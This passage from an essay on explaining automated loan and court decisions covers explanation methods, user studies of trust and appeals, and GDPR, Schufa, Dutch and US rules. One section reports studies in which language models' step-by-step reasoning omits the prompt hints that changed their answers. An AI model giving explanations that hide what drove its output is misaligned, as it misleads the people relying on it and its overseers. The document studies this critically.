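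Other tests measure less than they appear to. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which predicts how well chemicals dissolve, compared narratives about a trained model with narratives about a version that had random settings. The two sets were very different, which shows that the language model wasn't simply repeating general chemistry. The paper concludes that the text is strictly faithful to the evidence, but the test doesn't establish this, because a narrator that reversed the direction of every factor would also write different text when the evidence changed.

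*NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical system's narratives covered 94.2% of the total SHAP attribution and scored 0.807 on criteria such as how well they made sense to people, compared with 0.558 for SHAP alone. A narrative can cover a factor and still describe it incorrectly, so a coverage score should come with a separate score for whether the direction of each factor's effect is right. Using another language model as the judge may not help much, since *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that such judges match human conclusions on broad qualities but are weaker at verifying numbers.

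A table of SHAP values can't confirm the background claims that make a narrative feel complete. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) therefore separates a narrative's faithfulness from its assumptions, meaning the general knowledge that the language model adds. "Low income leaves little room for unexpected bills" is one such assumption. A lender that can't check it against evidence about borrowers should leave it out.

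### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can also make a decision and then explain it. This case is harder because the lender has no SHAP table to compare with the explanation. The explanation sounds like a first-hand account because it comes from the system that made the decision, but it may not describe how the system reached that decision.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave language models multiple-choice questions and biased some of the prompts, either by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A) or by suggesting a wrong answer. The models chose the favoured answer more often, even when it was wrong. Suggesting a wrong answer caused the largest fall in accuracy, 36 percentage points. The models' step-by-step explanations supported the wrong answers and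 almost never mentioned the bias in the prompt.

Those models are now several generations old, and many newer ones write out long reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of these by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where a hint changed the answer. Longer reasoning seems to give models more room to disclose what influenced them, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

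Some designers now use self-explanations to support another model's decisions. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts diabetes with a conventional model. A language model can put the LIME output into plain words, using medical reference texts. It also makes its own prediction from the patient's data and explains it. The system shows this second explanation only if the two models agree, which happened 82% of the time. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of either kind of explanation.

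Requiring agreement prevents an obvious contradiction, but two models can agree for different reasons. Suppose a language model refused every applicant with a low income and a short time in the job. It would agree with the lender on the applicant in the example and on 75% of the population. Its explanation of her refusal could describe its own rule accurately, but it would cite her short time in the job and leave out the missed payment, so a lender that sent her this explanation would be describing the wrong model.

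An outsider can test part of a self-explanation with queries. If a language model rejects the applicant and cites her missed payment, she can resubmit the same application without it and see whether the answer changes, though she may need to repeat the query because answers can vary. An influence that the explanation omits is much harder to discover, because she has to guess it before she can test it. Turpin's team and the Anthropic researchers knew which influences to test because they had planted them.

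## How explanations change trust and judgment

The lender's first letter to the loan applicant cited her missed payment and her short time in the job. The letter might make her feel better informed and trust the lender more, but it would still mislead her about what would get her the loan. It might also discourage her from disputing a missed payment that was really a bank error.

Experiments on explanations measure at least four outcomes: whether people feel informed, whether they trust the model, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether they rely on it only when it is right. These outcomes often do not change together, so researchers cannot reliably infer the others from measuring one.

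### Feeling informed and predicting the model

People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the favour was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. When the favour was larger, the empty reason stopped helping. In a small laboratory study of a nutrition app in 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as real ones. A loan refusal is a serious matter, so the photocopier result alone gives a lender little reason to think that an empty letter would satisfy an applicant. But because empty explanations sometimes work, an experiment should compare a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none.

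Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared how people rated explanations with how well they could predict a model's output. They collected 2,166 predictions about two neural networks from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

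In one kind of test, the students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers again. In the other, they saw a case and the model's answer, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The second test is close to what a refused applicant needs, since she wants to know what would happen if her record were different. The researchers chose cases on which the model was wrong half the time, so the students could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

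Before seeing explanations, the students predicted the model correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% of the time for income. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed this, in percentage points, and how the students rated it on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Change, reviews | Change, income | Rating, reviews | Rating, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
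| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Similar known case | +3.68 | +1.68 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Edits that flip the answer | −1.93 | +5.27 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| All four combined | +3.80 | +0.33 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's 11-point gain on the income data is statistically significant, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way. When the researchers regrouped the responses by kind of test, showing a similar known case improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points, but that method needs a specially built model, so it is not model-agnostic. With twenty comparisons across the two groupings, about one would normally reach significance by chance. The sample was also small enough to miss real benefits. I'd therefore treat the LIME result as encouraging rather than settled.

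Students' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations improved their predictions. Students rated the combined explanations among the best, but these barely improved their predictions on the income data. Across the review cases, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is compatible with no relationship.

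One failure shows why a true explanation may not help. The model had rated a review as positive, and the anchor for that answer was the word "bittersweet". In the altered version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the anchor no longer applied and the students had to guess the model's new answer, which was negative. The anchor for the loan refusal also doesn't cover cases where its condition isn't met.

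### Trust and checking

Greater trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is reliable. LIME's explanation of the wolf classifier was useful because it showed that the classifier relied on snow, which gave people a reason to trust it less. Researchers who judge explanations only by how much they increase trust would count that one as a failure.

Some explanations may increase trust in particular contexts but not necessarily in others, according to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of ninety studies. Those studies cover topics as different as data governance, algorithmic bias and interface design, so even a precise average across them would be hard to apply to a letter explaining a loan decision.

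Trust may also affect whether people check an AI's claims. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged factual claims with the help of an AI verdict, an explanation of it and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice. They also used the explanation more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29), though both correlations are weak. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

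The cause could run the other way, because people who check may find mistakes and lose trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same correlations, quotes a participant who found the AI less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence. In that paper, the researchers also changed their own description of the trust questionnaire, reinterpreting it as a measure of "subjective reliance".

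The loan applicant's evidence is her bank statement. If a fluent letter makes her less likely to look at it, she is worse off, even if every sentence in the letter is true. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or reasoning. It proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust is low, so that they stop dismissing good advice. This could help where a model is usually right, but it would be dangerous when a person's doubt is correct, because the system would respond to every sign of doubt with more reasons to agree.

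### Relying on a model only when it is right

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from a model, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she follows 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so she makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, which gives 72 + 6 = 78. Her accuracy improves, but she accepts 14 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. The lender would get 80 decisions right by following the model every time.

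For any yes/no decision, the accuracy of a person working with a model is

Accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w)

Suppose a model has accuracy a, and a person follows a share r of its right recommendations and a share w of its wrong ones. If an explanation raises r and w by the same amount d, the person's accuracy changes by (2a − 1)d, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy by making people follow the model more often, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad.

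Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this weakness in earlier studies. (This Bansal is not Hase's co-author.) The studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in each one the AI did better alone than with a human. In one study, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

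Bansal's team instead chose tasks on which the AI and the humans were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, book reviews or questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that either LIME or a person had selected. For the law school questions, it was a short argument written by a person. Participants on the review tasks earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

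On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence. Adding LIME's highlights for the recommended answer did not change the score significantly (88%). Explanations also brought no significant gain over confidence scores on the other tasks.

Overall accuracy stayed flat on the beer reviews and the law school questions because explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, these effects cancel out only if acceptance of wrong advice rises about five times as much as acceptance of right advice. But on the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes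 on these reviews, so they learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried explaining the second-most-likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. When a person wrote or selected these explanations, 70% of the participants on the beer task said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the law school questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. But the participants who saw the explanations did not make significantly more accurate decisions.

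Expertise does not reliably protect people from being misled by explanations. Bansal and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can lead data scientists to trust a model too much when deciding whether to deploy it. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misread charts from SHAP and a similar tool.

Unfaithful explanations may be responsible for these results, and people might do better if they could see the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this on 1,250 people who estimated the prices of New York flats. Four groups saw the same predictions, but the researchers presented the model as using either two features or eight, and either showed its formula or presented it as a black box. A fifth group had no model.

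People who saw a two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though most people would have done better if they had followed the model more.

The most revealing case was an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and made no adjustment for the unusual combination, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, found the same result.

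Seeing a formula does not always make people worse at noticing errors. In a third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm did not appear. In a fourth, it disappeared when a message pointed out that the flats were unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people may have fixed on the model's number or had too much detail in front of them to notice the bathrooms. If so, a lender could improve its officers' judgment more by flagging unusual applications, or by having officers form a view before they see the score, than by adding another chart. However, loan officers have more experience than online volunteers and might not need the help.

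### An unfavourable court ruling

The loan applicant can't override the model, but she can accept or contest a refusal. An experiment on her situation has to measure which she does.

According to a press release from UCD Smurfit School, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

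Explanations raised cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22. Affective trust, which is more emotional, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with one of the process and 4.33 with one of the outcome. These changes are large for a few paragraphs of text, but even with an explanation, the average participant still leaned slightly towards appealing.

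The kind of explanation mattered surprisingly little. Explaining how an AI works in general lowered people's intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and explaining how it reached this recommendation lowered it by 0.93, even though the general explanation contains much less about a person's own case. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on people learning why they lost.

The researchers interpret an explanation as a signal of respect. They report that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Other research makes this plausible. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling than people who experienced an unfair one. The effect on trust was clear only among people who did not strongly attribute the outcome to external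 causes.

Respect may not be the only reason, though. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. A hearing and a more interpretable decision both narrowed the gap, but the gap seemed to come more from beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. If explanations work partly by changing those beliefs, it matters whether the beliefs are true.

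There are good reasons to welcome the Dublin result. People who lose in court have an interest in respectful treatment whatever the outcome, and someone who has rightly lost is better off understanding this before paying for a hopeless appeal. Her initial distrust may also have been excessive. But the explanations may have discouraged people from seeking a remedy, and a weaker intention to appeal is a loss for someone whose ruling was wrong. The reported results compare different explanations of an unfavourable ruling, but they don't compare correct rulings with mistaken ones.

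The 61% to 72% attributed to respect doesn't settle this, because both readings can be true. A person can feel respected and therefore give up an appeal she would have won. The researchers also varied the explanations, not how respected people felt, so people who trusted the process more for some other reason may have reported feeling more respected as a result.

We also do not know whether people would behave this way in a real case. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK evidence, found no study of how people were affected when their own legal matter went through an AI-assisted process. The evaluations it found were of the people operating the systems.

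### Informing or persuading

A better experiment would vary whether the decision was wrong. In a version based on the loan, every participant would play the refused applicant. Half would get a bank statement confirming the missed payment, and the rest would get one showing that they had paid on time, so the refusal was a mistake. Within each half, only some participants would get an explanation.

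An explanation that informs people should make them less likely to appeal against a sound refusal and more likely to appeal against a mistaken one. An explanation that only persuades would reduce both kinds of appeal. With invented figures, the percentages who appeal might look like this:

| Letter | Sound refusals | Mistaken refusals | All refusals, if one in ten is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
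| Explanation that informs | 30 | 80 | 35 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Both explanations reduce the overall appeal rate from 50% to 35%, so a lender that looked only at that rate could not tell them apart. But if the lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them by mistake, 80 of those 100 appeal after the informative explanation and only 35 after the persuasive one, compared with 50 when the lender explains nothing.

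To measure the effect of respect, the experiment needs one more letter, which is courteous and personal but gives no reasons. The photocopier test used the same logic. If the courteous letter reduces appeals against sound and mistaken refusals alike, respectful treatment can discourage people from appealing even when it gives them no information about the decision. If only the letter with reasons helps people identify mistaken refusals, that benefit comes from the reasons.

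Participants must be able to recognise the mistake from what they know, or even a perfect explanation would fail the test. A letter that mentions only the low income would also be useful, because it might make people with a wrongly recorded payment less likely to appeal than no explanation would. Participants should pay a small fee to appeal and earn more if they overturn a mistaken refusal. People who only imagine a refusal have no reason to weigh the cost of appealing or to read the bank statement carefully.

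Lenders could run a small version of this test on their own letters. Few organisations seem likely to do so unprompted, given how rare user studies were in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. A lender is more likely to try several letters on real applicants and keep the one that draws the fewest complaints. This would tend to select the most persuasive letter, even if nobody at the lender meant to mislead applicants.

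## Explanations required by law

A lender that can choose the wording of its refusal letters may keep whichever version draws the fewest complaints, but the law limits that choice. In the European Union and the United States, a refused applicant has a right to some explanation of the decision, largely so that she can find and dispute mistakes. Neither system treats the explanation as proof that the refusal was right. Other rules, such as bans on using certain facts about a person, cover whether it was.

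### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase entitles people to an explanation of their own case.

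The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her, and the company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

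An Austrian federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. The company told CK nothing more, and when she tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council refused, saying she had already received enough information. She took the council to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company owed CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check all this, the company should also give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

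The Court of Justice held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and let her see which of her data the company used. Complex processing doesn't excuse a company from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

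### Testing the methods against the judgment

"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful to the model. A letter giving the reasons loan officers used to give would fail this requirement if the model decided on other grounds, however sensible those reasons sound. But the suggestion about changed data describes something close to a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they reveal nothing about a model's internal logic. It is odd to require an explanation of the procedure actually applied and then accept one that omits the procedure.

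The two passages are consistent if "procedure and principles" means how a person's data affect the result, not how the software computes it. The Court's reasoning supports this reading, because it derives the right from its purpose of letting people understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it. The loan applicant can contest her refusal without knowing that the formula multiplies L by M, as long as she knows that the refusal required both the low income and the missed payment. On this reading, a model-agnostic explanation can satisfy the GDPR in principle.

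Whether a particular one does so depends on what she could do with it. Suppose the missed payment is a bank's clerical error:

| What the lender sends | Is it true of the model? | Does it help her contest the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The formula and the cutoff | Yes | Only if she can work through the formula |
| LIME weights, all eight cases equal | Approximately | Poorly. She would calculate a score of 0.50 without the missed payment and think that correcting it was pointless |
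| Shapley shares, measured against the population | Yes, as shares | Poorly. She would calculate 0.56 and draw the same conclusion |
| "With an adequate income, you would have got the loan" | Yes | No |
| "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" | Yes | Yes |
| "We refuse everyone with a low income and a missed payment" | Yes | Partly. She would know to check the missed payment, but not that correcting it would be enough |

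The sentence in the fourth row exposes a problem with the Court's suggestion. It tells her how a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it is useless to her. A national court could avoid the problem by reading the suggestion broadly, since it refers to variation in the data that the company took into account, not to one change of the company's choosing. The judgment does not settle whether that reading is correct.

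A separate part of Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her data, which gives her another way to find the error. The two rights work best together, because in a long file she needs the explanation to know which entries to check.

Decisions are also harder to explain when one company calculates the score and another uses it to decide. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a bank or other business relies heavily on it. The duty to explain then falls on the credit bureau, which has the formula but may not know the bank's cutoff. If a bureau had calculated the loan applicant's score, it could tell her that she would have scored 0.40 without the missed payment, but only the lender could tell her that 0.40 would have got her the loan. The bureau could also truthfully list her short time in the job as a factor,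 because it raises her score, and she could not tell that it never changes this lender's decisions.

### Trade secrets and the power to check

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state can't decide the outcome in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

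An applicant who receives an explanation usually can't tell whether it is faithful, and the judgment doesn't require companies to give her the means to check. An authority that holds the formula can check it for her. CK's case shows why such a check is needed. The Vienna court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told her was untrue, because the disclosed score was good but she had been refused. The Court of Justice added that if the profile behind the refusal differed from the one she had seen, the company would have to explain the difference.

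Enforcement through individual complaints is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. The dispute concerned a contract for €10 a month. Few people would persist that long, so a company can expect to get away with most of its bad explanations if authorities act only when someone complains.

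An authority can also stop the scoring, whatever explanation the company has given. In a redacted decision published by noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, the authority prohibited a company from scoring the complainant's ability to pay where the scores were used for automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The objection was to the automated decisions themselves, so a clearer letter explaining them would not have removed it.

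### The Schufa rulings

In 2023, four people asked Schufa, a German credit bureau, how it had calculated their scores. Schufa sent them tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, and referred them to the internet for more information, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). In 2025, a regional appeal court in Dresden found this inadequate and ordered Schufa to disclose, among other things, how it had weighted the most important criteria.

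Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned those orders on 21 October 2026 and sent the cases back. As Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) explains, the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had harmed anyone. The right to an explanation arises only if a third party, such as a bank, relied decisively on the score when it refused or ended a contract.

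A refused customer would normally find it impossible to prove that the score was decisive, because she can't see how the bank decided. The federal court therefore requires her to show only that Schufa sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at about the same time, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Schufa can rebut the presumption, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) points out, so not every refusal will lead to an explanation.

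Querying Schufa's model could not replace this presumption, because queries can show what moved a score but not what the bank did with it. Timing is weak evidence, since a bank might refuse a customer on the same day because she already owes it money. But the customer can get that evidence, and Schufa is better placed than she is to find out what happened.

Schufa welcomed the rulings as confirming its practice in central respects. But the federal court also held that if the four people turn out to have a right to an explanation, the 2023 letters did not provide one. An equivalent letter to the loan applicant would give her score of 0.80, the label "high risk" and an estimated 80% chance of failing to repay, which all express the same fact without explaining why she received that score.

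Granting the right only after a refusal makes some sense if its purpose is to let people contest decisions, but it doesn't help those who want to avoid being refused. Someone with a poor credit score who plans to apply for a mortgage next year can't use Article 15 to find out how the bureau arrived at the score until she has been refused.

German law changes on this point on 20 November 2026, when a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act takes effect. Reuters reports that the section obliges Schufa to explain its methods transparently, whether or not the person has lost a contract, though new disputes may follow. *Schufa ab 20. November* (2026) reports that the section also bars the scoring it regulates from using certain facts, including sex, age, name, health data and information from social networks. Sex and age were two of the four factors behind the Finnish refusal described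 earlier. In Germany, someone in that man's position would only need to show that the score used his sex, and would no longer have to prove that this was unfair.

Schufa began offering a new score in March 2026 but will keep supplying older ones until the end of 2028 at the latest. For the older scores, its free data copy is to list the data used, the criteria given the most weight and a measure of forecast quality, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026). But the ranking of criteria can depend on the reference, as with the Shapley shares, so two honest bureaus using the same formula could list them in opposite orders.

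### Dutch draft guidance

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published more detailed draft guidelines on 21 April 2026 and invited comments until 26 May. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes two kinds of explanation that companies would have to give for automated decision-making (ADM). A general explanation covers the whole process, including the categories of data and their overall weighting, and people should get it without asking, usually before the decision. A personal explanation covers the individual case and is available on request. It includes the data that served as factors, their weight in the decision, and intermediate steps such as scores.

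The distinction is close to the one between global and local explanations, and the loan model shows why the authority is right to want both. A missed payment raises the score by 0.40 for the half of applicants with low incomes and by zero for everyone else, so the average increase is 0.20. Any applicant who received only the general explanation, based on that average, would misjudge the effect on her own score.

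According to Hogan Lovells, the draft discusses two techniques for explaining the decisions of complex models. The first is to list the factors that weighed most, such as a borrower's income and the size of the loan. The second is to tell the borrower what would have to be different in her data for the decision to change. The authority warns that companies may have to supplement both. The loan example shows why the first may need it. "Your income and your payment record played an important role" is true, but the applicant can't learn from it that correcting either one would have been enough.

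The authority also advises companies to avoid words such as "may", "could" and "possibly", citing an Amsterdam court ruling that they are unclear. The advice is good, because an applicant learns almost nothing from "a missed payment may have affected the result". But it is easier to follow with some methods than with others. A lender can state a counterfactual without hedging after a single query. If it relies on a surrogate fitted to a few thousand random samples, or on an anchor that holds for 95% of similar cases, it needs some hedging to be accurate. Checking the claim with further queries until the hedge is unnecessary is a better way to comply than simply deleting the hedge.

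A company may limit an explanation to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming the system, but it must identify a real, protected interest and not just a general worry. It must also tell the person that the explanation is limited and say why. If the company can't disclose the algorithm, one compromise in the draft is to explain what the algorithm does. Model-agnostic methods are well suited to this. The auditor's account of the loan model ("refuses applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment") would give the applicant what she needs without revealing the model's coefficients.

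The draft recommends a layered format, in which people first see the decision, their rights and the most relevant data, and can then click through to a personal explanation of how the algorithm produced the decision. Layering shortens what people see first, but it makes the order of the reasons more important because many people won't click through.

### When a person takes part in the decision

Article 22 applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal. The 2023 ruling on scores limits this workaround. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

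Two other EU laws also cover decisions that are only partly automated. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive applies to any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Germany implemented it through the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). The directive gives consumers the right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and the right to ask the lender to review the decision. This may be more useful to the loan applicant because it applies to the lender, which knows its own cutoff.

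Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as first adopted in 2024, this right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

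Post-hoc methods leave out the system's role in the decision. If a loan officer saw a score of 0.80 and refused the applicant, explaining the model would account for the score. Explaining the system's role would also require saying whether the officer could overrule the system and whether she ever does.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Congress added the requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly so that applicants could correct mistakes and learn where their credit fell short, and partly to make it harder for lenders to discriminate. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, either in its notice or when the applicant asks. Saying that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score isn't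 enough.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered, and it can't leave out a principal one. It has to disclose a factor even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons probably won't help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the time was too short.

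This format resembles an attribution list without the numbers, and it also doesn't show how the reasons combine. The loan applicant could receive "income" and "delinquent credit obligations" as two separate reasons without learning that neither was enough on its own for a refusal. The lender might add "length of employment", since the model scores it and the list would still have fewer than four entries. Whether that counts as a principal reason for the refusal depends on whether the lender is explaining the score or the decision.

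The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed, or those on which she did worst compared with all applicants. It may use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either one. These rules suit a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points. The loan model has an interaction, so the lender needs something like Shapley values to produce points for each factor, and the two permitted comparisons then disagree:

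| Compared with | Missed payment | Low income | Under a year in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed (score 0.40) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants (average score 0.29) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The people who only just passed also have low incomes and new jobs, so the first comparison leaves the missed payment as the only reason. A letter giving only that reason would be very useful if the missed payment was an error, but it would mislead her if she then assumed her income was fine. The second comparison gives a longer list, which includes a factor that had no effect on the outcome.

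The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the rules to complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 said that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that the lender has to be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample form that many lenders use, which lists common reasons. A lender can't tick the closest reason on the form if the real one is different or more specific. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

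Circulars are guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them. The duty to give accurate and specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so a lender that relied on an unvalidated explanation would be taking a legal risk even without the circulars.

### Opposed interests

All these rules assume that the company giving the explanation will try to explain well. Bordt and colleagues think this assumption is wrong in most of the situations where the law demands explanations. A developer who uses LIME to find a fault in her own model has reason to choose the setting that reveals most, but a lender explaining a refusal to someone who may sue has reason to choose the setting that reveals least, or at least the one that gives the applicant the weakest case.

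Opposed interests matter largely because there is no agreed standard for which attribution of a complex model's decision is correct, so a court has nothing to compare the lender's explanation with. Accountants also work for the companies whose books they prepare, but the cash in a bank account is a matter of fact. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference population, and can also choose among models of similar accuracy. The applicant sees one result and can't tell how many others the lender could have sent. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't fulfil the law's purpose under these conditions.

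Suppose the loan lender knows that its payment records are unreliable and would prefer the applicant not to check them. It can put her income first with any of three methods, and another lender with the same model could mostly do the reverse:

| Method | To put low income first | To put the missed payment first |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Explain the score with any of the kernel widths tried earlier | Not available with those settings. Explaining the decision gives a tie |
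| Shapley values | Use an applicant with no risk factors as the reference | Use the population average |
| Counterfactual | Divide each change by the feature's standard deviation | Count changed features and break the tie in its favour |

The lender could even report that three independent methods produced the same main reason, income. This would look like strong corroboration, and every number would be correct. Providers can also make a biased model appear harmless.

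The argument is strong against explanations that consist of weights or shares, but weaker against counterfactuals, which at least give the applicant a true statement she can check. It also assumes that the lender's freedom is fixed, when it depends partly on how the rules are written. The American commentary allows two comparisons and anything similar to either, but a regulator could allow just one.

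### Prescribed methods, disclosure and audits

If a regulator prescribed the method and its settings, a lender could no longer pick a convenient reason for each applicant. Even a simple rule that the reference must be someone the lender approved would prevent some abuses. Without that rule, a lender could compare a refused applicant with another refused applicant who had spent longer in their job, and attribute the whole difference in score to time in the job.

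However, prescribing the wrong method would make every letter consistent but unhelpful. If every lender had to report Shapley shares measured against the population, the loan applicant would still not know that correcting the missed payment would get her the loan.

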